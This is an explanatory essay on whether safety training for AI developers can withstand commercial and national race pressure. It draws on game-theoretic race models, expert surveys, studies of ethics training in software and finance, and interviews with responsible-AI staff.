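# Can safety training for AI developers withstand competition between firms and states?

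## Safety training for AI developers and the pressure to move first

Safety training for AI developers teaches the people who build AI systems to recognise, measure and reduce the risks of those systems. Universities offer courses, research organisations run fellowships, and some companies train their own staff. Much of this training is only a few years old. The reasoning behind it is that developers who know what can go wrong will build safer systems, and that people who never use those systems will be better protected.

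AI developers mostly work for firms that compete for customers, in countries that compete for military and economic advantage. Some of this competition is a race in which finishing first brings a large extra reward, so taking time for caution puts that reward at risk. A well-trained engineer may know which test the company should run, but the company may skip it because the test takes three weeks and a rival is ready now. Whether safety training protects the public therefore depends on much that happens after the training ends.

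### Who teaches what to whom

Harvard ran its first AI safety course in the autumn of 2025, under the computer scientist Boaz Barak. The head teaching assistant's account, *Reflections on TA-ing Harvard's first AI safety course*, reports 274 expressions of interest and a class of 69. The staff selected students partly by asking applicants to reproduce an experiment on emergent misalignment, the finding that a language model trained on one narrow kind of bad behaviour can start behaving badly in general. In later assignments, students reproduced a result from a published safety paper, changed something, and checked whether the result still held. Princeton University's seminar *COS 598A* (2025) covered broader questions, including whether current safeguards are sufficient and how to improve them.

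Fellowships take people further, into their own research. The best documented is MATS, a nonprofit that pairs fellows with mentors from research institutes and from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, three frontier developers (companies that train the most capable AI models). Its call for applicants, *Apply to MATS Summer 2026*, reports 446 fellows over four years and offers a twelve-week fellowship with a $15,000 stipend. A later call, *MATS Autumn 2026 Fellowship*, announced a move to three cohorts a year. MATS says about 80% of its alumni now work in AI safety or security, though people who apply were probably already heading into the field. OpenAI has set up its own pilot fellowship for outside researchers, scheduled from 14 September 2026 to 5 February 2027.

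Company courses reach the people who build and ship products. Microsoft's *Responsible AI in 2026* describes training thousands of engineers and product managers on topics that include threats from AI agents, which are systems that take actions on a user's behalf. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* gives a larger figure of nearly 20,000 people, but that total includes policymakers and customers as well as engineers.

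AI safety teachers often come from the companies competing to build AI. Barak divides his time between Harvard and OpenAI's alignment team, which works on making models behave as their makers intend. He raised the potential conflict of interest himself in *Learnings from AI safety course so far*. He tried to bring in a range of speakers but admitted that OpenAI's people were easier for him to get. Insiders know the systems best, but their students may also pick up their sense of which risks justify a delay.

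Here, "safety training" always means training people. In most writing on AI, "training" means adjusting a model's internal numbers until its outputs improve, and "safety training" usually means adjusting the model so that it declines to help with, say, a weapon. In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) use "train" in this sense when they describe companies that train models to refuse harmful requests. A course like UMass Amherst's *Computer Science 690S* (2026) connects the two senses by teaching students methods for fitting an AI system's goals to human values. But training developers does not ensure enough safety work on models. A company could hire every graduate of that course and still give its next model a week of safety work when the graduates would have asked for two months.

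### From the lesson to the public

For a lesson to protect anyone outside the classroom, a whole chain of events has to hold:

1. A developer learns that a system carries some risk.
2. The developer judges the risk rightly, without shrugging it off or inflating it.
3. The developer speaks up.
4. The firm changes its decision: it delays the release, adds a safeguard or drops the product.
5. Rivals do not undo the change by releasing something just as dangerous.

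Training most directly affects learning and judging, but even there it can only teach methods that already exist. Bengio and colleagues report that developers cannot always predict what a new model will do, and that tests before release often fail to predict behaviour in the real world. A good course can at least teach developers how much to distrust test results.

Training may help developers somewhat in speaking up about hazards. A developer who can name a hazard precisely and knows that colleagues share the worry can raise it more easily. Other professions have tested how far training changes conduct at work. Training changes a firm's decision only if the trained person makes that decision or the people who make it listen. A course at one firm also does not directly change how other firms behave.

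Suppose, using made-up numbers, that developers' learning, judging and speaking up each go well 90% of the time, that the firm listens half the time, and that rivals' responses leave the improvement in place one time in five. All five steps then succeed about 7% of the time. Perfect training, after which developers always learn, judge rightly and speak up, would raise that to 10%. The remaining failures come from the firm's decision and the rivals' response, which better courses for developers do little to change.

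Technical safety researchers seem to accept that a lack of knowledge is only part of the problem. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a statement of common ground among AI researchers from around the world, calls for more research on managing risk, but its contributors do not claim that scientific progress is sufficient or even the main bottleneck. They worry that some kinds of AI incident may persist even though established technical practice could prevent them.

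### Two firms and one prize

A simple game shows how competition can undo what people have learned. Two firms compete for a prize worth 100, such as most of a new market, and each chooses to be cautious or hasty. If both are cautious, they are equally likely to win, so each has an expected payoff of 50. A hasty firm beats a cautious one 90% of the time, but each hasty firm also has an independent chance *p* of causing a disaster that leaves both firms with nothing.

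If *p* is 10%, a firm that hurries alone avoids disaster 90% of the time and then has a 90% chance of winning, so it expects 0.9 × 0.9 × 100 = 81. Its cautious rival expects 0.9 × 0.1 × 100 = 9. If both hurry, the prize survives only if neither causes a disaster, which has a probability of 0.9 × 0.9 = 81%, so each firm expects half of 81, or 40.5.

| A firm's expected payoff at *p* = 10% | Rival is cautious | Rival is hasty |
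|---|---|---|
| The firm is cautious | 50 | 9 |
| The firm is hasty | 81 | 40.5 |

A best reply is the choice that serves a party best, given what its rival does. Haste is a firm's best reply whether its rival is cautious, where it yields 81 rather than 50, or hasty, where it yields 40.5 rather than 9. An equilibrium is a set of choices in which each party's choice is a best reply to the others', and the only equilibrium in this game is for both firms to hurry. Each then gets 40.5, when each could have had 50 if both had been cautious. Economists call this a collective action problem, in which each party does what is best for itself and all end up worse off than if they had agreed.

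*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) defines the "AI race" as competitive pressure towards unsafe deployment "despite this being in no one's best interest". *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes the same mechanism as a sequence in which one company reduces its safety testing to release sooner, and the others then feel pressure to reduce theirs.

The result depends heavily on how much haste helps a firm to win. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) cautions that competition does not always reduce safety, because liability, coordination and the commercial value of a reliable product can all change the outcome. The same is true in the game. If customers care enough about reliability that a hasty firm beats a cautious one less than 55% of the time, instead of 90%, then with *p* still at 10%, caution is a firm's best choice whatever its rival does,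 even without safety training. The problem arises when being first is very valuable, as many people in the industry believe it is for the most capable AI systems.

#### What learning about the risk changes

Suppose a training course correctly convinces the heads of both firms that *p* is 30%. If only one firm hurries, it now expects 63, still more than the 50 it would get if both were cautious. If its rival hurries, a firm expects 24.5 from hurrying too and only 7 from being cautious. Both firms therefore still hurry, even though they now know that they will lose more than half of what they would get if both were cautious.

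If its rival is cautious, a firm expects 90(1 − *p*) from haste and 50 from caution, so caution is the better reply only when *p* exceeds 4/9, or about 44%. If the rival is hasty, the firm expects 50(1 − *p*)² from haste and 10(1 − *p*) from caution, so caution is better only when *p* exceeds 80%.

When the risk is between 44% and 80%, the game has two equilibria, one in which both firms are cautious and one in which both are hasty. Each firm does best by matching the other, so the outcome depends on what each expects the other to do. Shared training could plausibly help most in this range. If both firms have learned that the risk is 60%, and each knows that the other has learned it, caution is a safe choice for both. But suppose one firm believes the risk is 60% and knows that its rival believes it is 10%. The rival will hurry whatever the first firm does. The better-informed firm then expects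 8 from haste and 4 from caution, so it hurries too, even though it thinks disaster is more likely than not.

#### What a change of values changes

So far the firms have cared only about the prize, and they get zero from a disaster, just as they do from losing an ordinary contest. But a disaster may hurt many people who own no shares in either firm, and training might lead a decision-maker to count that harm. We can write it as a loss *L*, in the same units as the prize, and set *p* back to 10%.

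Against a cautious rival, haste raises the firm's expected winnings by 31 (from 50 to 81) and the chance of disaster by ten percentage points. The decision-maker therefore prefers caution if a tenth of *L* exceeds 31, so *L* must be above 310. Against a hasty rival, haste raises expected winnings by 31.5 (from 9 to 40.5). The rival's haste already makes the chance of disaster 10%, and the firm's own haste adds only nine points, bringing it to 19%. The decision-maker then prefers caution if *L* exceeds 31.5 divided by 0.09, or 350. Above 350, the decision-maker prefers caution whatever the rival does.

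A loss of 350 is three and a half times the value of the whole prize, but anyone who takes a large public catastrophe seriously might well set the loss higher. The change in values also works at a risk of 10%, where knowledge alone had no effect.

Safety training works only on the people who receive it. Suppose one firm's chief executive has an *L* of 400 and is cautious, while the other's has an *L* of zero and hurries. Compared with a race between two hasty firms, the chance of disaster falls from 19% to 10%, so the public benefits from unilateral restraint, in which one party slows down while its rivals remain free to go on. But the careful firm's expected winnings fall from 40.5 to 9, and the careless firm's double to 81. If there is another product to race for next year, the careless firm will probably enter that race richer.

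Or suppose the person with an *L* of 400 is an engineer, and the chief executive of the same firm has an *L* of zero. The firm then hurries, and the chance of disaster stays at 19%, unless the engineer can persuade the chief executive or, by leaving, give the firm a reason to slow down. The effect of training therefore depends heavily on whether the people trained are the ones who decide. In the game, the chance of disaster falls to zero if one executive at each firm has the right values, but it may not fall at all if a thousand engineers at one firm have them. The programmes described earlier mainly teach students, researchers, engineers and product managers, few of whom set the release date of a frontier model.

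A model with two firms and one all-or-nothing choice greatly simplifies the industry, and researchers have built fuller race models with more competitors and varying degrees of caution.

### How experts rate competitive pressure

People who study AI risk treat competition as a serious danger in its own right. The most detailed recent evidence comes from *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), which reports a Delphi study. In this kind of study, experts answer the same questions in several anonymous rounds, see one another's ratings and reasons, and may revise their own. Between September and November 2025, 272 experts from 37 countries rated 24 risks. One was "competitive dynamics", meaning that developers or states rush AI systems out for advantage and so become more likely to release unsafe ones.

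Competitive dynamics averaged 3.49 on a severity scale from 1 to 5, level with dangerous AI capabilities and with AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks at the top of the list. The panel estimated a 16.6% chance (95% interval 12.0% to 21.6%) that competition would lead to a catastrophic outcome by 2030 if organisations and governments carried on as they were. A catastrophic outcome meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses.

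When the panel assumed that companies and governments would make pragmatic, cost-effective efforts to reduce risk, the figure for competition fell to 7%, one of the largest drops in the study. Dangerous capabilities fell by a similar number of points, from 21.5% to 12%, but the proportional drop was larger for competition. This may mean that the experts think racing is fixable. One panellist argued that it would take only a little coordination, such as a mutual insurance company through which developers police each other, but was less certain about rivalry between states. However, the study's design cannot separate a belief that a risk is tractable from other reasons for a lower number. Saeri and colleagues also kept the description of the mitigations deliberately brief, so different experts may have had quite different policies in mind.

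Another panellist predicted that companies will release models "even when internally they understand that outsized harms are probable", and drew a comparison with the car and chemical industries. Saeri and colleagues argue that a developer that slows down for safety puts itself at a competitive disadvantage while the benefit goes to society at large, an explanation that closely fits the two-firm game. They conclude that voluntary action by developers is not enough.

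These numbers are expert opinions, and there are reasons to think the experts lean towards alarm. Panellists rated severity only for risks in which they claimed expertise, some had put themselves forward, and Saeri and colleagues note that specialists often give extreme outcomes higher odds than skilled forecasters do. When experts from every field picked the three risks that worried them most, competitive dynamics did not make the top five. The study covered how bad each risk is and who should deal with it, but not which remedies work, which is the question that matters most for training.

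Bengio and colleagues, who drew on more than 100 experts and on research published before December 2025, are more guarded. They write that firms that invest heavily in reducing risk "may face" a competitive disadvantage, and that a developer that delays a release for more testing risks losing market share to less cautious rivals. Countries may face the same trade-off if they believe others are not taking comparable care. However, twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025. These policies set out the tests a model must pass and the safeguards it must have before further training or release.

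It is much less clear whether any of this would withstand competitive pressure. Bengio and colleagues find limited evidence that leading developers' voluntary safety measures work over the long term, and limited evidence on how well risk management practices work in the real world. Part of the reason is that, without much incident reporting or monitoring, outsiders struggle to tell how consistently companies follow these practices.

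## Does training change what professionals do at work?

No published study appears to have measured whether safety training changes a company's decision to release an AI system. The closest evidence comes from other kinds of work, and at first it seems contradictory. In one experiment, software developers gave much the same answers whether or not they had just seen a code of ethics. But US investment advisers who had to study more ethics for a licensing exam later committed noticeably less misconduct.

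### A code of ethics for software developers

The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society, publishes a code of ethics meant as a basis for ethical decisions. *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill, 2018) tested whether the code serves that purpose. The researchers recruited 63 students from a software engineering course and 105 professional developers in the US with at least five years' experience. Each participant imagined being the new lead developer at a fictional company and worked through 11 short scenarios, most adapted from dilemmas programmers had posted online. For each scenario, they chose one of two actions or said they were unsure.

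The researchers randomly chose 29 of the students and 49 of the professionals to see the ACM code. They read that the code was the backbone of the company's culture, saw a brief version of it, and could open the full text in another tab. The others read only that strong ethical standards were the backbone of the culture.

None of the 11 scenarios showed a statistically significant difference between the answers of people who had seen the code of ethics and those who had not. One scenario resembled the Volkswagen scandal, in which software in diesel cars detected official emissions tests and cut pollution only while they ran. Among professionals, 21 of the 49 who had seen the code of ethics said they would write software to evade a test, as did 21 of the 56 who had not.

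This experiment is weaker evidence against ethics training than it looks, partly because the groups were small. If the code had cut the share of professionals willing to cheat by a quarter, say from 40% to 30%, an experiment of this size would have missed the change about four times in five. The comparison group had also just read that their employer prized ethics, so the experiment tested what the text of the code adds to a general reminder. Some scenarios left almost no room for improvement. When the choice was between copying company data to a personal drive and staying late at the office, 59 of the 63 students chose to stay late. Participants also reported only what they would do, without the pressure of a real deadline or boss.

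At the end of the study, participants were asked whether they had recognised any news stories in the scenarios. None of the 19 students who mentioned the Volkswagen scandal was willing to write the cheating software, while 12 of the other 44 students were. McNamara and colleagues suggest that developers may learn more from seeing how a decision resembles a notorious case than from reading a list of principles. That is plausible, but the study did not randomly assign students to learn about the scandal, and students who follow such news may already care more about ethics.

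### An ethics exam for investment advisers

In the United States, a financial representative who wants to sell investment advice has to register as an adviser and pass a set of exams. One of them, the Series 66, covers technical subjects such as capital market theory, as well as rules and ethics, including the adviser's duty to put the investor's interest before their own. In 2010, the share of questions on rules and ethics fell from 80% to 50%, in response to calls for more technical training. Candidates still had to pass the exam, but they had less reason to study ethics.

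In *Can ethics be taught?*, Kowaleski, Sutherland and Vetter (2020) used this change to estimate the effect of the ethics material. They compared advisers who had passed the old exam with advisers who had passed the new one, matching people who worked for the same employer in the same place in the same year. Those who had passed the old exam were a quarter less likely to commit misconduct. Because of the matching, neither a dishonest firm nor a bad year for the markets could explain the difference.

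Sutherland (2020), in *Study finds ethics can be taught—in finance, at least*, adds that the data covered nearly 1.2 million representatives and advisers from 2007 to 2017 and that the reduction applies to any given year after passing. Misconduct here ranges from failing to tell a customer about an investment's risk to forging signatures and theft. Hypothetically, if eight in every thousand advisers who took the new exam committed misconduct each year, about six would have done so after the old one.

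The exam change was not a randomised experiment, so people who qualified in 2008 may differ from people who qualified in 2012 in ways unrelated to the exam questions. The researchers controlled for experience but could not control for everything. Still, the effect appeared mostly among the people one would expect teaching to influence. *Can ethics be taught?* (Roddel, 2019), a University of Notre Dame article about the research, reports that the amount of ethics material mattered most for people with no earlier misconduct, and least or not at all for people who had already offended or had spent several years in the industry. The researchers attribute this to "priming", meaning that people who meet the rules early are better prepared to behave well later.

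Part of the change seems to have been in advisers' values. The drop in misconduct included fraud and theft, which people know are wrong without taking an exam, and Kowaleski and colleagues conclude that the exam affected advisers' sense of acceptable conduct as well as their knowledge of specific rules. In a statement from MIT Sloan, Sutherland suggests that ethics training can make people care more about their reputation and feel worse about doing wrong. In the two-firm game, this kind of change made a decision-maker prefer caution even when the risk of disaster was only 10%. But if newcomers respond most, training will have the least effect on the executives who set release dates, most of whom have been in the business for years.

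The advisers' careers changed too. In 2016 it came out that the bank Wells Fargo had opened millions of fake accounts to generate fees and meet sales targets. Among its investment advisers, those who had taken the exam with more ethics content were the most likely to leave afterward. Sutherland reports that across the industry, firms were more likely to have a scandal the year after such advisers left. Outsiders could treat these departures as a warning, but the departures also leave the firm with fewer people who might object to later misconduct.

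### Why the two results may both be right

The two studies tested very different amounts of training. Advisers have to study for their exam because they must pass it to do the job, while the developers were shown a short summary on a screen. When McNamara and colleagues checked whether inattention explained their result, they counted a student as having engaged with the code if the student had opened the full text or stayed on the background page for thirty seconds. They recorded answers from a single sitting, while Kowaleski and colleagues had ten years of misconduct records from a very large workforce. A small experiment that found no effect from a brief reminder does not contradict a very large study that found a one-fourth reduction in misconduct after an exam.

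Advisers also work under a regulator, need a registration to practise, and have their offences listed in a public database. Those who took the old exam and those who took the new one answered to the same regulator, so the regulator can't explain the difference between them. The ethics content is the most likely explanation. Such content may still depend on enforcement to work, because a reputation is worth more when customers and employers can look it up. Nobody has repeated the comparison in an unregulated occupation, so it is unknown how much of the effect would remain there.

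Research on codes of ethics gives some reason to think that training would change little of what professionals do at work. *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI* (Mittelstadt, 2019) cites a meta-analysis (a study that pools the results of others) in which simply having a code had no discernible effect on unethical behaviour. Codes made a difference only where organisations built them into their culture and enforced them.

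Writers on AI ethics often treat it as settled that ethical guidance has no effect on developers. Some of that confidence rests on the one small experiment. Mittelstadt cites it as showing little effect on developers' "day-to-day decision-making", which the experiment did not measure. *On the Efficiency of Ethics as a Governing Tool for Artificial Intelligence* (Corrêa, De Oliveira and Massmann, 2022) relies on it too. Hagendorff (2019), in *The Ethics of AI Ethics*, concludes that ethics guidelines most often do not affect decisions in AI, but he reached that view by comparing 21 guidelines with what he knew of practice in the field, without measuring anybody's behaviour. The adviser study is better evidence than any of these, and its results support training.

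However, the study is evidence about choices a person can make alone. An adviser can refuse to forge a signature without persuading anyone, but an engineer who thinks a model is unsafe cannot postpone its release alone. The study therefore supports the steps from training to a person's own conduct, but it provides little evidence about whether trained staff can change what their firm does. At Wells Fargo, the researchers observed trained advisers leaving but did not observe them stopping the fake accounts.

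### What fellowships are known to achieve

AI safety fellowships have no evidence comparable to the adviser study. The best-known figure is that 80% of MATS alumni work in AI safety or security, but measuring the fellowship's effect would require knowing how many of them would have done so without it. If 70% of the applicants MATS narrowly rejected also ended up in the field, the fellowship would have redirected about ten of every hundred fellows into it. That may be well worth the money, but it is a much smaller effect than 80% suggests. If the figure for rejected applicants were 30%, the fellowship would have redirected about fifty.

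A fellowship could find out whether its training changes what professionals do at work by following applicants who fell just short of its cut-off and comparing them with those just above it, since the two groups should be similar. Voluntary alumni surveys are a poor substitute because people who have stayed in the field are more likely to respond, and a survey sent only to alumni has no comparison group.

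Even a perfect study of graduates' careers would not show what they do when a launch date approaches. Some join frontier developers. One view is that these companies will build their models anyway, so the public is better off if the people testing them know what to look for. A graduate who finds a serious flaw before release and gets it fixed protects the public.

The other is that such graduates help the company to race. Making a model follow its instructions more reliably makes it safer and also easier to sell. Respected safety staff may also make a company look more responsible than it is. Hagendorff argues that companies use written guidelines to suggest to legislators that the industry can govern itself and needs no binding law. He was not writing about recruitment, but a well-known safety team could reassure legislators at least as well as written guidelines do.

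Whether a graduate of safety training makes a company's work safer probably depends on the job. A graduate whose test can stop a launch is a safeguard, but one who reports to a team that has already fixed the launch date mostly adds skill and respectability. Counting the alumni at each company would not show how many hold each kind of job.

The effect of courses about military uses of AI is also hard to measure. The UN Office for Disarmament Affairs and the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) have run a programme for civilian AI practitioners about the risks their work could pose to peace and security. Someone who builds navigation software for delivery drones may never have considered who else could use it, so even a short workshop might teach them something. But the organisers cannot learn from attendance figures and feedback forms whether participants later ask more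 questions about a client, hold back a risky tool or turn down a contract. To find out, they would need to track what participants do at work and compare them with similar people who did not attend.

### What stops trained staff from acting

*Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) draws on interviews with 25 people, most of whom worked or had worked on responsible AI at large technology companies. They did not lack training, as 24 of them had graduate degrees, and most found their colleagues friendly to the idea of ethics. They met resistance when a recommendation threatened a product launch. Product teams said they had no time because leadership had set the date. One former ethics worker said that sometimes no vice-president would back the ethics team if it got in the way of a launch.

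Company metrics made this worse. Firms judged staff by figures such as revenue and monthly users, so careers depended on meeting deadlines and improving those figures. One intern said he was asked to prove that keeping a harmful feature would lose the company more money than removing it, and that he never saw anyone meet that standard. Frequent reorganisations also broke up the working relationships that ethics staff relied on to get things done, and the same intern had three bosses in three months.

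Objecting was also personally risky. One man who had started the AI ethics work at his previous company left because he expected to be the one to discover a problem just before or after a launch. He would have had to blow the whistle, and he saw nothing in place to protect him. Ali and colleagues report that people from marginalised backgrounds felt this kind of pressure more often.

The interviewees sometimes succeeded. They did better when they joined a project at the design stage, before anyone had much to lose by changing course, and when they presented a concern as a matter of product quality. One researcher avoided the words "fairness" and "ethics" and told teams that she was there to help them make a better product. This works when safety and quality coincide, but it would be less useful to someone arguing for a three-month delay to a product that works well and that customers want.

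Ali and colleagues approached more than 150 people to get 25 interviews, and many of those who declined cited non-disclosure agreements or legal advice. The people who agreed may have been unusually frustrated, or the people with the worst stories may have felt unable to talk. The interviews therefore show how obstruction happens but not how common it is. The companies were also much bigger than OpenAI or Anthropic were at the time.

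The ethics staff in these interviews generally believed that product managers, who decide what a team builds and when, held the power. For *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers*, Smith, Luka and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 product managers and surveyed 303 people in product roles who use generative AI. But many of the managers assumed that another team was dealing with ethics, or left the decision to people above them. One who wanted a promotion could not get it without shipping, because "promotions and rewards are very tied to shipping stuff".

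In the survey, 42.6% of respondents had taken training in ethical or responsible AI, but only 14.2% had done adversarial testing, or deliberately trying to make a system misbehave. About a quarter of respondents worked in product marketing and would not normally run such tests, which makes the gap somewhat less worrying. The answers also give some support for more training. About 77% said it was unclear what responsible use looked like, and 39% complained of a lack of training, slightly more than the 37% who cited a lack of incentives.

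Smith and colleagues then looked at which workplace conditions were associated with which practices. People could do some things on their own, such as protecting private data or asking what a model's limitations were. Audits, adversarial testing and delaying a product needed support from the organisation. The strongest association was between having a company policy on generative AI and doing adversarial testing, with an odds ratio of 14.4. If 5% of people without a policy did such testing, that ratio would correspond to about 43% of people with one, which is a very large difference but less than a 14-fold one.

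A company that takes safety seriously may both write policies and run tests, so the policies may not be what leads to the testing. The answers were self-reported, and Google funded the research. Only a fifth of the respondents worked in information technology, so few can have been building frontier models. But the finding fits what the ethics staff said. Individuals handled the easy precautions themselves, while those that took up a company's time depended on its leaders.

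Volkswagen is an extreme example. McNamara and colleagues recount that software engineers there objected to management about the emissions software but did not take their concerns to the authorities. The company used the software anyway. By 2017 the scandal had cost it $30 billion, and researchers estimated that the extra pollution had caused 59 early deaths in the United States alone. The engineers had recognised the problem and raised it inside the firm, which is most of what a safety course could have taught them to do.

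### The comparison with medicine

Doctors also work for organisations that need money, yet medical ethics constrains what they do. Many statements of AI ethics borrow its principles, such as preventing harm and respecting people's autonomy. Mittelstadt argues that these principles will not have the same force in AI, because AI development lacks four things that support them in medicine.

- **A common aim.** Doctors share the goal of promoting the patient's health, and they have a fiduciary duty, meaning a legal obligation to act in the patient's interest. A private AI company and its staff owe that kind of duty mainly to shareholders.
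- **A professional history.** Medicine has revised its standards over generations, often after terrible abuses. The Nuremberg Code of 1947, for example, followed the Nazis' experiments on human beings. AI developers come from many disciplines and have no comparable tradition of what a good practitioner does.
- **Tested methods.** Ethics committees, licensing boards and a stock of difficult cases help doctors turn a principle into a decision about a particular patient. AI developers have to work out for themselves what "fairness" requires of a particular system.
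- **Accountability.** A negligent doctor can lose the right to practise. The ACM can expel a member, who can go on writing software the next day.

Mittelstadt accepts that personal conviction sometimes leads developers to behave well, and he finds some hope in protests by Google employees. But he thinks it is unacceptable for the public to have to rely on developers' convictions when those who act on them often face serious personal consequences. The same objection applies to safety training without institutional support, however good the teaching is.

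Corrêa and colleagues accept most of this diagnosis but are more hopeful because of what happened in medicine. They consider bioethics a success because its debates gradually led to laws; human cloning, for instance, is now illegal in most places. They think AI can follow the same route, through better professional education and legal regulation of both developers and the industry. They see the lack of a regulated profession as a practical obstacle, because without one it is hard to say who the new standards would apply to. Their argument counters the claim that AI development can never become like medicine, but they reject as firmly as Mittelstadt does the idea that education could be enough without law.

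Finance has no Hippocratic oath, and few people would call its workers a moral community devoted to their customers' welfare. Yet investment advisers have a fiduciary duty, take an exam and register, and under those conditions the amount of ethics they studied made a measurable difference to their conduct. If that is right, a legal duty and a credible sanction might be enough for training to affect AI developers' conduct, even without medicine's centuries of shared tradition.

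Mittelstadt's proposals include licensing the developers of high-risk systems, perhaps starting with those who build facial recognition for the police. This would be harder than licensing doctors because large teams in several countries build AI systems together, no single person may fully understand the result, and investigators can rarely trace a failure to one engineer's decision. He also warns against treating the failures of organisations as the failures of individuals, which a licence would do if it punished junior engineers for their employer's decisions.

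A licence would change an engineer's incentives in a way that a course cannot. At present, an engineer who refuses to approve a hasty release risks losing a promotion, while one who approves it usually risks very little. If engineers could lose their licences for approving such a release, approval would be risky too, and the company could not get round a refusal simply by asking someone less scrupulous, who would also have a licence to lose. The same would be true at every rival company under the same law, but not at companies in countries that don't require a licence.

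## Why trained developers may still hurry: race models and a laboratory test

Safety training could change a race in three ways. It could make safety work more productive, so that a company gets more protection from the same time and computing power. It could make one company more careful but not its rivals. Or it could make every company more careful. Economists and AI researchers have built models of races that can compare these changes, and their results are less gloomy than those of the two-firm game. Training usually lowers the risk in the models, but the size of the benefit depends on who is trained, and sometimes a more careful company makes a disaster more likely.

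### Teams of unequal skill

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2016) set out the best-known model in *Racing to the Precipice*. Several teams race to build the first very powerful AI system. Each team has a random capability *c* between zero and a maximum, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. The winner's system then causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

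The teams also differ in how much they mind losing. A team values its own safe success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's safe success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is its enmity towards the rival. At *e* = 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities, the leader is 0.2 ahead, and enmity is 0.8. If the leader chooses a safety level of 0.5, the follower can win with any level below 0.3, so winning is worth up to almost 0.3 to it. Letting the leader win is worth only 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1, so the follower undercuts. To prevent this, the leader has to lower its own safety level to 0.25, where the follower gets 0.05 whether it undercuts or lets the leader win. The chance of disaster is then 75%, even though both teams know exactly how dangerous their choices are.

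In general, the leader's highest safety level in equilibrium is its lead divided by the follower's enmity, here 0.2/0.8, or 0.25. Other equilibria have less safety. Doubling the lead or halving the enmity would double this maximum to 0.5.

Suppose training halves how much each precaution slows a team down. If both teams learn the new methods, the leader can raise its safety level to 0.5, and the chance of disaster falls from 75% to 50%. If only the leader's staff learn them, it falls to about 33%. But if only the follower's staff learn them, it rises slightly, to 78%, because the follower is now a stronger competitor.

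A change of values can reduce the risk even more in a race between two teams. If the follower insists on full precautions, the leader can take them too and still win, so the risk disappears. If the leader insists on full precautions, it loses, but the follower can win with a safety level just below 0.8, which leaves about a 20% chance of disaster.

This encouraging result doesn't survive a third team. Put one 0.1 behind the follower, with the same enmity, and suppose that each team knows the others' policies:

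| Team that insists on full precautions | Winner | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| None | Leader | 75% |
| Leader only | Second team | 87.5% |
| Second team only | Leader | 62.5% |
| Third team only | Leader | 75% |
| All three | Leader | 0% |

A careful leader makes things worse because it drops out of contention and leaves a closer race between the second and third teams. The second team is only 0.1 ahead, so it can maintain a safety level of just 0.125. A careful third team changes nothing, because the leader's choice never depended on it. The example is made up, but its results follow from the model's rules, so it is hard to claim that one company's restraint is always good or always pointless.

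Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman found that more teams and more enmity between them can increase the danger, especially when winning depends more on taking risks than on skill. Their model leaves out a lot, including any chance for teams to change their safety level after seeing what the others do.

### Two firms that can pause

Companies can watch one another and adjust their speed as they go. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can do this. At every moment, each firm chooses how fast to develop its technology, from a complete pause to full speed. A safety threshold rises steadily at a speed *g*, which is a fraction of the firms' top speed. The threshold could represent the state of research on controlling AI, or how well institutions have prepared for it.

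There is no risk until the more advanced firm's capability passes the threshold. After that, a disaster could permanently end both firms' profits, which are all the firms care about. A firm's profit grows at rate *α* with its own capability and shrinks at a smaller rate *β* with its rival's.

Two kinds of behaviour matter most. In racing, both firms go at full speed whatever happens. In pacing, firms that are level with each other keep to the safety threshold, and if they are moderately above it, they pause until it catches up. Which of these is an equilibrium depends on the "effective hazard", the constant rate of disaster that would cost racing firms as much as the changing rate they really face:

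- If the effective hazard is below (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*), racing is an equilibrium, and firms that start level at the threshold cannot sustain pacing.
- If it is between (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*) and (1 − *g*)*α*, racing and pacing are both equilibria.
- If it is above (1 − *g*)*α*, pacing is an equilibrium and racing is not.

With *α* = 2, *β* = 1 and safety advancing at half of top speed, the boundaries are 0.5 and 1. Fudenberg and Koh work through a case between them, with an effective hazard of 0.9. Against a rival that will race regardless, a firm with a small lead earns 0.3396 per unit of its initial profit flow if it slows down and 0.3448 if it races. That difference of about 1.5% is enough to keep a profit-maximising firm racing, even though both firms would earn more if they paced together.

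Training that corrects beliefs about risk can help most here. If both firms wrongly think the hazard is below the lower boundary, a good course could raise their estimates into the range where pacing is possible, though each firm would still have to expect restraint from the other. Fudenberg and Koh also note that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms counted losses to society, which training in values tries to teach them to do.

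#### Why faster safety research may not end the race

In this model, more productive safety work corresponds to a higher *g*, which favours pacing. If the disaster rate jumped to a fixed level as soon as a firm crossed the threshold, fast enough safety progress would eliminate the racing equilibrium.

The result is different when the hazard is linear, meaning that it starts at zero and rises in proportion to the firms' distance above the threshold. Fudenberg and Koh show that racing can then remain an equilibrium even if safety advances almost as fast as the firms' top speed. Faster safety reduces the gain from racing, but it also reduces the risk, because racing firms pull ahead of the threshold more slowly. Since the gain and the risk shrink together, racing can still be worthwhile for the firms.

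When safety advances at half of top speed, the paper's formulas make racing an equilibrium as long as the disaster rate rises by no more than about 7.4 per unit of distance above the threshold. As safety approaches top speed, that limit falls only to 4. Both figures use the same profit rates as before and the paper's discount rate of 3. A field full of excellent safety researchers could therefore still have a racing equilibrium if the hazard rose gently enough, though the race would be much less dangerous than before.

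#### When firms do pause

Fudenberg and Koh consider the case where firms start level at the safety threshold and the ceiling on the hazard is moderate. They find that for restraint to last, pacing together must be worth at least as much to each firm as racing together, from every point the firms will reach. When this holds, each firm keeps to the threshold because it expects that breaking away would make its rival race forever.

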